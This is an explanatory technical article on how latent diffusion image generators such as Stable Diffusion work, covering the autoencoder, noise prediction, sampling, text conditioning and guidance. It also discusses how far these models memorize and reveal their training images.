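# Latent diffusion models and the Stable Diffusion family: how they work and what they reveal about their training images

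## How image generators learn from captioned images

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Diffusion models, which became the dominant kind around 2022, are trained to remove noise from images. They make a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it a little at a time. Latent diffusion models do this on a compressed version of the image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) gave them their name. The best known is Stable Diffusion, which the company Stability AI released to the public in August 2022. Latent diffusion models developed from a simpler design that works directly on pixels, and most of the vocabulary comes from that earlier design.

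### Images, networks and weights

A digital image is a grid of numbers. Each pixel in a color image has three numbers, usually integers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A 512-by-512-pixel image therefore has 786,432 numbers. An image generator is a mathematical function that outputs such a grid.

The function is a neural network. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates the idea with a much smaller formula, 2x + 5, which has the general form ax + b and the parameters 2 and 5. Changing the parameters to 4 and 7 produces a different output from the same input. A neural network is a far longer formula with far more parameters, called weights. The version of Stable Diffusion that Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) studied in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* has 890 million weights.

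The weights start as random numbers, so the output is meaningless at first. Each training step gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers hope the weights will come to capture patterns that carry over to new cases, which the Copyright Office calls generalization and contrasts with memorizing the examples. A developer who releases a model publishes the file of weights and need not include the training images.

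A text-to-image model learns from pairs of images and captions, largely gathered from the web. A previously trained network called a text encoder turns each caption into lists of numbers, which the generator receives along with the image. Over many pairs, training adjusts the generator's weights so that they link the word "horse" to certain arrangements of pixels, without anyone writing a rule for what a horse looks like. When a user later types a prompt, it takes the caption's place.

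Training from random weights on a broad collection of images produces a base model. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and trains further, often on a much smaller set of images, so the model keeps most of what it learned. A little fine-tuning can be enough. Rombach and colleagues trained a network to fill in masked parts of photographs, using crops 256 pixels wide, and noticed that the quality differed at 512. The network adjusted after half a pass through the data at the larger size. When the fine-tuning images are new, the resulting model has been trained on two sets of images, and whoever fine-tuned it may know only the second set.

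### Learning to predict noise

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) sets out the method that later models build on. A fixed procedure, which involves no learning, mixes random noise into a training image over T steps (1,000 in the paper) until almost nothing of the picture remains. The network learns to reverse this process.

The pixel values first go from the range 0 to 255 onto a scale from −1 to 1. Each step then adds a small dose of noise, with a variance that rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. Conveniently, nobody has to run the steps one after another, because a single formula jumps straight to any step t:

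xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the clean image, ε is a grid of random draws from a standard bell curve, and aₜ is a number that falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows. With this schedule, the multiplier on the clean image is about 0.006 at step 1,000.

To train the network, the computer picks an image, a random step and some fresh noise, computes the noisy version xₜ, and feeds in xₜ together with t. The network returns a guess ε̂ at the noise. The loss, meaning the error that training tries to shrink, is the squared difference between the two, averaged over images, steps and noise:

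L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

In a text-conditioned model the network also receives the encoded caption, and the rest stays the same.

The example below uses a grayscale picture of four pixels, running from white to black, with made-up values for the noise and the network's prediction. Around step 207 of the schedule, aₜ is 0.64, so the formula multiplies the pixel values by 0.8 and adds 0.6 times the noise.

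| Pixel | Scaled (x₀) | Noise (ε) | Noisy pixel (xₜ) | Predicted noise (ε̂) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| 204 | 0.6 | −1.0 | −0.12 | −0.7 | 0.09 |
| 51 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 0.42 | 1.1 | 0.16 |
| 0 | −1.0 | 0.2 | −0.68 | 0.2 | 0.00 |

The noise has made the dark third pixel brighter than the light second one. The loss on this example is 0.26, the sum of the last column, and training adjusts the weights to make the prediction for the same input slightly better next time. Putting the predicted noise back into the formula and solving for x₀ gives 1.08, 0.38, −0.30 and −1.00 as an estimate of the clean picture. The pixels are in the right order of brightness again, though the middle two are too close in value.

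Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the picture, because you can calculate either one from the other and the noisy grid. If the weights stored a training picture in full and its caption were enough to retrieve it, the network could compute the noise exactly at every step, and its loss on that picture would be zero. Nothing in the formula penalizes this kind of memorization, but the same weights also have to work for an enormous number of other pictures, which makes memorization harder.

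Generation runs the procedure backwards. The computer fills a grid with random numbers, uses the network to predict the noise in it, subtracts a small fraction of that prediction (about 0.7% at step 207), and adds a little fresh randomness. It repeats this down to step 1, where it adds no randomness. A different starting grid normally leads to a different picture, even with the same prompt. Some later models predict the direction from noise to image instead of the noise. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that these formulations share one mathematical rule for moving random grids toward realistic images.

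### The cost of working in pixels

Researchers usually evaluate such generators with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). An image-recognition network called Inception turns a batch of generated pictures and a batch of real ones into numerical features, and FID measures how far apart the two batches are in the mean and covariance of those features. A lower score is considered better, but it compares whole batches, not individual pictures. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) describes cases with Stable Diffusion 1.5 where FID gets worse while a measure of per-image quality improves.

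On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, Ho and colleagues reached an FID of 3.17 with the plain squared error, compared with 13.51 with the more elaborate loss that the theory prescribes. The plain version puts less weight on images that are already almost clean, so training focuses more on the harder cases.

Within a year, diffusion models were producing larger pictures, but training them took a lot of computation. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) trained a model at 256 by 256 pixels on ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted into categories. It scored 4.59, where lower is better, compared with 6.95 for BigGAN-deep, a leading generator of the older adversarial type. Training took 962 days of computation on a single V100, Nvidia's data-center chip of the time, or about four months on a machine with eight of them. They estimated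 that BigGAN-deep took 128 to 256 V100-days. Their own system for 512 by 512 pixels took 1,914.

Rombach and colleagues reported that training the most powerful models took 150 to 1,000 V100-days, and that drawing 50,000 samples took about five days on one A100, the V100's successor, or between eight and nine seconds per image. Researchers customarily draw 50,000 samples to compute FID, so evaluating a finished model could take most of a week. The five-day figure is consistent with the 0.12 images per second that Rombach and colleagues list for Dhariwal and Nichol's plain model at 250 steps. The version that scored 4.59 also used a separate classifier to steer each step, and at 0.07 images per second it would have needed about eight days.

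A color picture of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 numbers. Running diffusion directly on the pixels is slow because the network has to process all of these numbers at every step, and each step has to wait for the one before. Much of this computation made little visible difference, since Ho and colleagues had found that most of the information their models encoded described details too fine for people to notice. Rombach and colleagues therefore put an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, around the diffusion model, so that the many steps run on a much smaller grid.

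### Five claims about one photograph

In the same paper they noted that generative models can reveal their training data, and that the extent of this for image diffusion models was "not yet fully understood". Dhariwal and Nichol had compared a handful of generated pictures with the three most similar training images for each, and concluded that the generated pictures were new. So few samples can show that copying is not the normal case, but they can't rule out that some training images can be reproduced.

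"Training-data exposure" can refer to five different claims, which people easily confuse: that an image was in the training set, that a test can show it was, that the model has memorized it, that someone can extract it from the model, and that the model has learned a style or subject without copying any one image. A hypothetical example helps distinguish them. Ines photographs a blue-tiled kiosk in a small harbor town and posts the picture on her blog with the caption "Kiosk at Varnes, low tide". A company's crawler collects the picture and caption, and the company trains a model on them.

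Ines's photograph was in the training set, whether or not anyone can tell. Membership inference means trying to determine from the model whether an image was used to train it. One natural test compares losses. If training has fitted the weights to her picture, the network should predict the noise added to it a little better than the noise added to similar pictures that the company never used. But if her photograph came up only once or twice among hundreds of millions, its loss may look just like the loss on a neighbor's unpublished shot of the same kiosk, and Ines would need the company's own records to know whether hers was used.

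Suppose the loss on Ines's photograph is measurably lower. The test then works, but it doesn't recover the photograph, because Ines had to supply it to run the test. Typing her caption produces pictures of various kiosks, none of which is hers. Nasr and colleagues accordingly rank membership inference as the weakest of the three attacks they consider. The next strongest completes an image from a known part, and the strongest recovers an image without having any of it.

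If four hundred travel sites have reposted a photograph, the model may be able to produce a nearly exact copy when given its caption. A model that can do this has memorized the image. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, say that a model has memorized a specific piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. On their account, memorization happens during training, so it is a property of the weights even if nobody ever types the caption. Extraction is something a user does. If the company offers the model only through a website that blocks any output resembling a known photograph, a visitor may be unable to extract a picture that the weights can still reproduce.

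Nasr and colleagues instead define memorization in terms of extraction. An image counts as memorized if some efficient procedure that isn't given the image can get a copy out of the model within a set distance of the original, and if the training set holds no more than a chosen number of near-duplicates of it. This brings memorization and extraction closer together, but they still differ, because an image can count as memorized even if nobody has yet found a procedure that extracts it.

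If a stranger does get the kiosk picture by typing the caption, that is strong evidence that the training set contained a near copy, though the copy may have come from one of the travel sites and not from Ines's blog. But it isn't evidence that the model has learned the kiosk as a subject. If someone prompts it for the same building in snow or from the water, the model might produce the low-tide photograph again or a building that looks nothing like the kiosk.

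A model can also draw a subject recognizably without copying any one picture of it. Suppose the crawler missed Ines's blog and every repost but collected hundreds of tourists' pictures of the kiosk. The model could then draw the kiosk recognizably from an angle that none of the tourists chose, and the drawing would not be evidence that it had trained on Ines's photograph. Nasr and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion, prompted for a photograph of Barack Obama, produced an unmistakable likeness. Even the closest training images were more than 0.3 away from it on a distance scale from 0 to 1, so the researchers did not count it as memorized. They added that the ability to make new, recognizable pictures of a particular person could still harm that person's privacy.

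## How the autoencoder compresses an image into a latent space

The autoencoder that Rombach and colleagues put around the diffusion model has two halves. The encoder, E, turns an image x into a smaller grid of numbers z, the latent. The decoder, D, turns the latent back into an image x̃:

z = E(x)

x̃ = D(z)

The reconstruction x̃ looks like x but isn't identical, because the encoder discards some detail. If the image is H pixels high and W pixels wide, and the latent is a grid with h rows and w columns, the downsampling factor is f = H/h = W/w. Each position in the grid holds c numbers, called channels, just as each pixel holds three. The latent space is the set of all such grids.

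Most layers in the encoder and decoder are convolutional, meaning they slide a small filter across the grid and compute each output number from a small neighborhood of input numbers. Stable Diffusion 1, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 all have a downsampling factor of 8, so their encoders halve the height and width three times and their decoders double them three times. Because the same filters apply everywhere, one autoencoder can process images of many sizes.

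At f = 8, each 8-by-8 patch of the image corresponds to one position in the latent, although pixels just outside the patch also have some influence. Stable Diffusion 1 replaces the patch's 192 numbers with four, one per channel. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) kept four channels for a model that makes larger pictures. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, raised the number to 16.

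| Model | Image | Numbers in the image | Latent | Numbers in the latent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 512×512×3 | 786,432 | 64×64×4 | 16,384 | 48 times |
| SDXL | 1024×1024×3 | 3,145,728 | 128×128×4 | 65,536 | 48 times |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1024×1024×3 | 3,145,728 | 128×128×16 | 262,144 | 12 times |

### Numbers and bits

The latent has 48 times fewer numbers than the image, but each number takes up more bits. A pixel value is a whole number stored in 8 bits, while a latent value can be any decimal number and is usually stored in 16 or 32 bits. At 32 bits, the latent of a 512-by-512 image is 12 times smaller than the uncompressed pixels (65,536 bytes compared with 786,432). For Stable Diffusion 3, the same calculation gives a factor of only 3. Storing the latent at 16 bits per number doubles both factors.

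Storage size is only an upper limit on how much a latent can record about a picture. In theory, a single number with unlimited digits could encode a whole photograph. According to *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025), the main practical obstacle is that neural networks tend to learn fairly simple functions, and packing a photograph into one number would require an extremely irregular function. Limited precision and the noise that many encoders add to their latents reduce the capacity further. So the number of values in a latent is a reasonable guide to how much detail survives, but it doesn't translate into a definite number of bits.

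### What the training rewards

During training, the encoder compresses an image, the decoder rebuilds it, and the computer adjusts the weights of both to reduce a loss with four parts, each with its own weighting:

L = pixel error + perceptual error + adversarial term + regularization

The pixel error is the average squared or absolute difference between the original and the reconstruction. Squared error alone leads to blur. Suppose a photograph shows a fence with alternating black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, and the latent records that there are stripes but not which color comes first. If the decoder draws stripes, it has an even chance of getting every pixel right or every pixel wrong, so the expected squared error is about 32,500 per pixel. If it paints the whole fence mid-gray, the squared error is always about 16,250, half as much, even though the result looks nothing like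 the original.

To compute the perceptual error, the computer passes the original image and its reconstruction through an image-recognition network with fixed weights and compares the resulting features. A striped fence has similar features to the same fence with its stripes shifted by one pixel, but very different features from a gray rectangle. Training with this error term therefore preserves much more texture.

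The adversarial term uses another network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish patches of original images from patches of reconstructions. The autoencoder's loss falls when the discriminator mistakes reconstructed patches for original ones. This favors crisp, realistic texture, even where it differs from the original. Rombach and colleagues combined the perceptual and adversarial terms to avoid the blur that comes from relying on pixel error alone.

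Dropping the pixel error isn't a good idea either. The other two terms are harder to optimize, and training on them alone tends to get stuck in bad solutions, according to *Generative modelling in latent space*.

Researchers usually report the pixel error as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

Rombach and colleagues measure reconstruction quality with peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where higher is better, and with the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between a set of originals and their reconstructions, where lower is better. The autoencoder of OpenAI's first DALL-E, which was trained with only a pixel loss at f = 8, has a PSNR of 22.8 and an FID of 32.0 on ImageNet photographs. One that Rombach and colleagues trained at the same f, with perceptual and adversarial losses added, has almost the same PSNR, 23.1, but an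 FID of 1.1. The two autoencoders differ in other ways too, so the losses may not explain the whole gap.

Stability AI's *Improved Autoencoders* describes two fine-tuned versions of the Stable Diffusion 1 decoder. The company trained one of them further with more emphasis on squared error. PSNR rose from 23.8 to 24.5, but FID worsened from 4.42 to 4.70, and the images became somewhat smoother.

### Keeping the latents under control

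The pixel, perceptual and adversarial terms depend only on the reconstruction, so they don't fix the scale of the latent. An encoder could multiply every latent value by 1,000 and the decoder could divide by 1,000 without changing the reconstructed image. This would be awkward for a diffusion model, which has to mix its input with noise of a known size. Rombach and colleagues tried two ways of regularizing the latent.

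In the version that Stable Diffusion uses, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each latent value, and the computer draws the value from the corresponding bell curve. The loss includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which measures how far this curve is from a standard one with mean 0 and variance 1:

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The penalty is zero only if μ is 0 and σ² is 1. If that were true for every image, the latent would be pure noise and give the decoder no information about the image. A strong penalty therefore ruins the reconstructions, while a weak one mainly discourages extreme values. Rombach and colleagues multiplied the penalty by about 0.000001. They also rescaled the finished latents to a standard deviation of 1, using an estimate from the first batch of training data.

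The KL penalty is the "variational" part of a variational autoencoder, or VAE, the usual name for this component. *Generative modelling in latent space* argues that the penalty is far too weak at the usual settings to make the latents follow a bell curve, although many descriptions say it does, and treats the "V" as mostly historical. The penalty's tiny weight and the separate rescaling step both support that view.

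The alternative is vector quantization. Training produces a codebook, a numbered list of typical latent vectors, and the decoder replaces the vector at each position with the nearest entry. This limits the information that gets through to at most 14 bits per position for a codebook of 16,384 entries. A 256-by-256 image at f = 8 has 1,024 positions, so the decoder rebuilds the picture from at most 1,792 bytes, about 110 times less than the raw pixels. If the codebook is too small, detail disappears. With 256 entries the limit falls to 1,024 bytes, and Rombach and colleagues measured a drop in PSNR from 23.1 to 22.4. Their KL version at the same downsampling factor reached 24.2.

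### Perceptual and semantic compression

Rombach and colleagues describe learning to generate images as two kinds of compression. Perceptual compression removes fine detail that people barely notice. Semantic compression captures what images contain and how the parts fit together. A diffusion model that works on pixels has to do both. In a latent diffusion model, the autoencoder does the perceptual compression and the diffusion model does the semantic compression.

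The exact position of every glint on the water in Ines's photograph of the kiosk is perceptual detail. If the decoder put the glints in slightly different places, she probably wouldn't notice unless she flipped back and forth between the two pictures. Semantic details include the kiosk having one roof, standing on the quay and casting its shadow away from the sun. The autoencoder has to preserve these when it compresses her photograph, but only the diffusion model has to learn what kiosks usually look like, because it has to produce a believable latent without starting from a photograph.

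This division matches what the latents look like. Stable Diffusion's latents, displayed as colors, resemble noisy, low-resolution pictures in which you can still recognize the animals. *Generative modelling in latent space* calls them "advanced pixels" for this reason. No number in the latent stands for "kiosk", and most autoencoders of this kind train without captions.

The boundary between fine detail and meaningful content isn't sharp. A letter on a distant sign is small enough to count as fine detail, but changing it changes what the sign means. The autoencoder has no general way to identify which small details matter. A larger downsampling factor makes this problem worse and also affects how well the diffusion model can learn.

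### How much the round trip loses

Podell and colleagues compared the autoencoders of three Stable Diffusion generations by compressing and rebuilding images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels. They measured structural similarity between the original and rebuilt images with SSIM, which reaches 1 when two images are identical.

| Autoencoder | PSNR | SSIM | Reconstruction FID |
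|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 23.4 | 0.69 | 5.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 24.5 | 0.71 | 4.7 |
| SDXL | 24.7 | 0.73 | 4.4 |

A PSNR of 23.4 corresponds to a typical error of about 17 on a scale from 0 to 255, and 24.7 to an error of about 15. These errors are not negligible, but many fall in texture, where they are hard to see.

Most of the improvement in PSNR came when Stability AI fine-tuned only the decoder for Stable Diffusion 2, which left the latents unchanged. For SDXL, Podell and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch, with batches of 256 images instead of 9, and gained another 0.2 decibels. Because this changed the encoder too, the SDXL decoder can't decode latents from the earlier models.

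PSNR also depends heavily on the test images. Stability AI measured 23.4 for the original autoencoder on COCO but 26.0 on a sample of LAION-Aesthetics, a set of web images selected for their visual appeal. That difference is twice the one between Stable Diffusion 1 and SDXL, so scores from different papers are hard to compare.

Adding channels helps more than retraining did. Esser and colleagues compared autoencoders with 4, 8 and 16 channels, all at f = 8, and found PSNRs of 25.12, 26.40 and 28.62. From 4 to 16 channels, the typical pixel error falls from about 14 to between 9 and 10, and the reconstruction FID improves from 2.41 to 1.06. The drawback is that the diffusion model has more numbers to predict, and Esser and colleagues found that larger models benefit more from the extra channels.

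The total number of values in the latent seems to affect reconstruction quality more than their arrangement does, at least up to a point. For a 256-by-256 image, Rombach and colleagues' autoencoders with f = 8 and 4 channels and with f = 16 and 16 channels both produce 4,096 values, and their PSNRs are 24.2 and 24.1. With f = 32 and 64 channels, the count is the same but the PSNR drops to 22.3. With f = 4 and 3 channels, the latent has 12,288 values and the PSNR is 27.5.

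### Small lettering and distant faces

Average scores can hide failures in small parts of a picture that people care about. In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on lettering and faces. They collected 6,000 images containing 76,126 words that a text-recognition program could read correctly, compressed and rebuilt each image, and ran the program again. A word counted only if every character was right, including capitals. For 17,700 faces, they used a face-recognition network to measure how similar each reconstruction was to the original, with 1 as the best score. The tests didn't involve a diffusion model, so every error came from resizing or the autoencoder.

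The results below are for 1024 by 1024 pixel images. "Small" means about 5 to 10 pixels across for text characters and about 20 to 50 for faces. Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a later release in the Stable Diffusion 3 line and also has 16 channels.

| Processing | Small words read correctly | Similarity of small faces |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing only | 95% | 1.00 |
| SDXL autoencoder | 31% | 0.50 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 autoencoder | 75% | 0.86 |

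The SDXL autoencoder lost more than two-thirds of the small words. This isn't surprising, because a character of this size covers roughly one position in the latent, where four numbers have to record which letter it is, along with its color, its shape and the background. The same autoencoder preserved 96% of words with characters more than about 20 pixels across. The autoencoder of Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 model, which also has 16 channels, did best on the small words, preserving 84% of them.

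PSNR and FID are poor guides to how well an autoencoder preserves small words. At 256 by 256 pixels, the SDXL autoencoder preserved 7% of small words and the Stable Diffusion 3.5 autoencoder preserved 36%, although their FIDs were similar (7.60 and 7.11). UniTok, an autoencoder with codebooks, preserved about twice as many small words as SDXL's despite a lower PSNR.

Wu and colleagues added 230,000 text-rich images to the training set of a codebook autoencoder at f = 8, but the share of words it preserved, across all sizes, rose only from 26.0% to 27.5%. Changing f from 16 to 8 had raised it from 3.0% to 26.0%, so for this kind of autoencoder, the limit came mostly from the design rather than the training images.

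Developers have since paid more attention to text in images. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) compares several autoencoders with f = 8 and 16 channels, including a separate test on documents, slides and posters with small text. *InsightTok* (2026) presents a codebook autoencoder aimed at text and faces. Its text accuracy was 29 percentage points higher than that of the next-best method at the same compression.

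These losses carry over to generated pictures. Esser and colleagues call reconstruction quality an upper bound on the quality the diffusion model can reach. The bound is more practical than strict, since some other latent might decode to a sharper picture than the encoder's, but the diffusion model learns from the encoder's latents. If it memorized the latent of Ines's photograph perfectly, the decoder would return the kiosk with the right tiles and boats, but perhaps with an illegible price list in the window. A copy from a latent diffusion model can therefore be unmistakable without matching the original pixel for pixel.

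### Latents, JPEGs and stored pictures

Like a JPEG file, a latent omits detail that people are unlikely to notice and needs a decoder to turn it back into a picture. But a JPEG encoder follows fixed rules and is designed to produce the smallest file at a given quality. Its last step assigns short codes to common patterns, and a small change in the picture can greatly alter the resulting string of bits, which would make the string hard for a generative model to learn from. The autoencoder preserves more of the picture's structure, so the top left of the latent still describes the top left of the picture. For storage alone, a JPEG can easily be the better choice.

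"Latent" is also an older term for the input of a generative adversarial network (GAN), the type of generator that includes BigGAN-deep. A GAN turns a single list of random numbers, often a few hundred, into a picture, and no number in the list corresponds to a particular place in the picture. A standard GAN also has no encoder, so finding a list that reproduces Ines's photograph would take a search, which might fail. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder uses a discriminator, an idea taken from GANs, but does not use this kind of input.

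The encoder computes a latent on demand for any image, so a latent is not a picture stored in the model. Ines could take a new photograph, run it through the Stable Diffusion encoder and decoder, and get back a close likeness, although no model has trained on it. The published scores depend on this ability, because Rombach and colleagues trained their autoencoders on a collection called OpenImages and tested them on ImageNet. A good reconstruction by itself is therefore no evidence that an image was in the training set, though some membership tests check for subtler traces in how the decoder behaves.

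### Separate training data, then frozen weights

The original Stable Diffusion autoencoder was trained on OpenImages, a different dataset from the captioned web images later used to train the diffusion model. To improve faces, Stability AI fine-tuned the decoder on equal parts of LAION-Aesthetics and LAION-Humans, an unreleased set of pictures of people. It left the encoder unchanged so that the new decoder would work with existing diffusion models. Ines's photograph could therefore have been used to train any, all or none of the encoder, decoder and diffusion model, and a list of one component's training images doesn't show whether the others were trained on it.

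After training the autoencoder, developers freeze its weights and train the diffusion model on its latents. If the diffusion loss also updated the encoder, the easiest way to lower that loss would be to remove information from the latents, which would make them more predictable. Researchers have trained both parts together, but they then have to balance the diffusion loss against reconstruction quality. Freezing the autoencoder avoids this problem and lets several diffusion models share it.

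It also means the encoder needs to process each training image only once. Esser and colleagues computed the latents for their entire dataset in advance and trained on them. Such a collection of latents is a compressed copy of the training images, and anyone who had it and the decoder could turn it back into recognizable pictures. But it is part of the developer's training data, separate from the weights the developer releases.

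## How diffusion and text guidance work in the latent space

Once the autoencoder is frozen, training a latent diffusion model is much like training a diffusion model on pixels, except that the denoising network receives noisy latents instead of noisy images.

### One training step

Suppose Ines's photograph of the kiosk, cropped to 512 by 512 pixels, comes up while a company is training Stable Diffusion 1. A training step then goes like this:

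1. The encoder compresses the photograph into a latent z of 64 × 64 × 4 numbers, and the text encoder turns "Kiosk at Varnes, low tide" into a list of vectors, y.
2. The computer picks a random noise level t between 1 and 1,000.
3. It draws a grid of random noise ε with the same shape as z and mixes the two: zₜ = √aₜ · z + √(1 − aₜ) · ε. With Stable Diffusion's schedule, level 500 gives 0.53 times the latent plus 0.85 times the noise.
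4. The denoising network receives zₜ, t and y, and returns a prediction ε̂ of the noise.
5. The computer measures the squared difference between ε and ε̂ and shifts the denoising network's weights slightly to reduce it.

In practice, each training update uses many images. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the Munich research group behind the first versions, lists a batch of 2,048 images spread over 256 A100 chips.

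The loss is

L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, y)‖², with z = E(x)

The latent diffusion loss is the text-conditioned pixel loss with the latent E(x) in place of the image x. The noise therefore has the shape of the latent, and the squared error covers 48 times fewer numbers. The decoder isn't used in this step, so the loss is not a comparison of two pictures. To run a loss-based membership test on her photograph, Ines would first have to put it through the encoder.

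Rescaling the latents also affects how much of them the noise hides. When Rombach and colleagues skipped this step with a KL-regularized autoencoder, the noise hid too little, and the model determined much of the image's content very early in generation.

### From random numbers to a picture

To generate a 512 × 512 picture, the computer fills a 64 × 64 × 4 grid with random numbers, removes noise from it over a few dozen steps, and then runs the decoder once. It doesn't need the encoder, because there is no picture to compress.

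Training uses 1,000 noise levels, but generation can skip most of them. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, introduced a sampling method, DDIM, that works with networks trained in the usual way and produces good images 10 to 50 times faster. At each step it estimates the clean latent and then mixes noise back in to reach the next, lower level s:

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

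zₛ = √aₛ · ẑ₀ + √(1 − aₛ) · ε̂

If one number in the latent is 1.0 at a level where aₜ is 0.36, and the network predicts that its noise is 1.1, the estimate of the clean value is (1.0 − 0.8 × 1.1) / 0.6 = 0.2. If aₛ is 0.64 at the next level, the new value is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.82. The network then makes a new prediction from the whole updated grid.

This version of DDIM adds back the noise that the network predicted rather than drawing new random noise, so the starting grid, the prompt and the settings fully determine the picture. Image-generation programs usually let the user set a "seed", a number from which the computer produces the starting grid, so that someone else can repeat the result.

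Sampling continues past the first estimate of the clean latent because squared error rewards averages, as it did with the striped fence. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* that an ideal network given pure noise would predict the mean of all the training images that fit the prompt. For "a kiosk by the sea", that mean is a blur because the kiosks stand in different places, but if only one training image fits a prompt, the mean is that image. Each later step starts from a grid that already fits some arrangements better than others, so the average covers fewer possibilities and the estimate gets sharper.

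Stable Diffusion starts generating from pure noise, which it never saw in training. Even at level 1,000, the noisy latent used in training still contains 0.068 times the clean one, about ten times as much as in the original pixel schedule. Averaging a channel over its 4,096 positions shrinks the noise to about 0.016, so the average of the original channel can still be detected. Lin and colleagues found that the network learns to rely on this leftover information about overall brightness. The average of pure noise is close to zero, so during generation the network produces a picture of medium brightness. Versions up to 2.1 failed even on the prompt "Solid black color".

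Lin and colleagues changed the schedule so that nothing of the image remains at the last noise level, made three related changes to training and sampling, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 50,000 steps. The new model could produce very dark and very bright pictures. Its FID was 21.66, compared with 22.96 for a copy fine-tuned on the same images without the changes. According to *SDXL-Lightning* (2024), SDXL kept the old schedule. The paper describes the effect as less obvious over many steps but particularly harmful to models that generate in only a few.

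The final decoding is a small part of the computation, because the decoder runs once while the denoising network runs at every step, usually twice. *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass through a FLUX decoder takes 92 milliseconds for a 1024-by-1024 picture on an Nvidia H800.

### How the prompt reaches the latent

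The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs one vector for each. Rombach and colleagues' text-to-image model accepts up to 77 tokens and represents each as a vector of 1,280 numbers. They trained its text encoder and denoising network together. Stable Diffusion 1 instead uses the text encoder from CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions, and leaves its weights unchanged.

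The vectors enter the denoising network through cross-attention layers, which sit at several depths. Each layer computes

Q = φ(zₜ) · W_Q

K = y · W_K

V = y · W_V

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here φ(zₜ) is the network's internal representation of the noisy latent, with one row per position in the grid. The three W matrices are learned during training. Each row of Q is the query for one position, and the matching rows of K and V are the key and value for one token. Queries and keys each have d numbers. Multiplying a query and a key entry by entry and adding the products gives a score for that position and token. Softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output for that position is the weighted average of the values.

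Suppose the prompt is "blue kiosk, snow", with one token per word and the comma ignored, and d is 4. A position on the kiosk's wall has the query (2, 1, 0, 1). The numbers are made up, and the value vectors have only two entries to keep the table short.

| Token | Key | Score | Score / √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| kiosk | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
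| snow | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (−10, 0) |

The first entry of the output is 6.7 − 0.9 = 5.8 and the second is 2.4. The network adjusts this result further and adds it to the numbers it already has for the position. A position on the ground has a different query and might give most of its weight to "snow". Rombach and colleagues' text-to-image model has a latent of 32 by 32 positions, so at full size a layer computes 1,024 × 77 weights. It does this several times in parallel, with different matrices.

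Training adjusts the W matrices only to improve the noise predictions, and nobody tells the network which part of a picture a word describes. If blue paint often accompanies the word "blue", a network that uses the word can predict the noise over a painted wall more accurately. The link between a word and the object it describes can still be weak. CompVis lists "A red cube on top of a blue sphere" as the kind of prompt that Stable Diffusion 1 handles badly. Only the information encoded in the text vectors and the weights links "red" to the cube rather than the sphere.

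Cross-attention also works for other inputs that can be turned into vectors. Rombach and colleagues used it for category labels and for boxes showing where objects should go. When the input was a picture, such as a photograph with a hole to fill, they shrank or encoded it to the size of the latent and attached it as extra channels. Stable Diffusion 3 replaces cross-attention with joint attention, in which text and image positions update each other.

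### Guidance

Cross-attention gives the network access to the prompt, but the pictures may still follow it only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a simple way to strengthen its influence. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, written ∅. The computer then exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅) + w · (ε̂(zₜ, t, y) − ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅))

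The sampler uses ε̃ in place of the ordinary prediction, and w is the guidance scale. If the prediction for one latent value is 0.20 with the empty prompt and 0.30 with "blue kiosk, snow", a scale of 1 gives 0.30, the ordinary prediction. A scale of 3 gives 0.50, and a scale of 7.5 gives 0.95, well above both predictions. Ho and Salimans define w as 1 lower, so their 0.3 is 1.3 on the scale used here and in most software.

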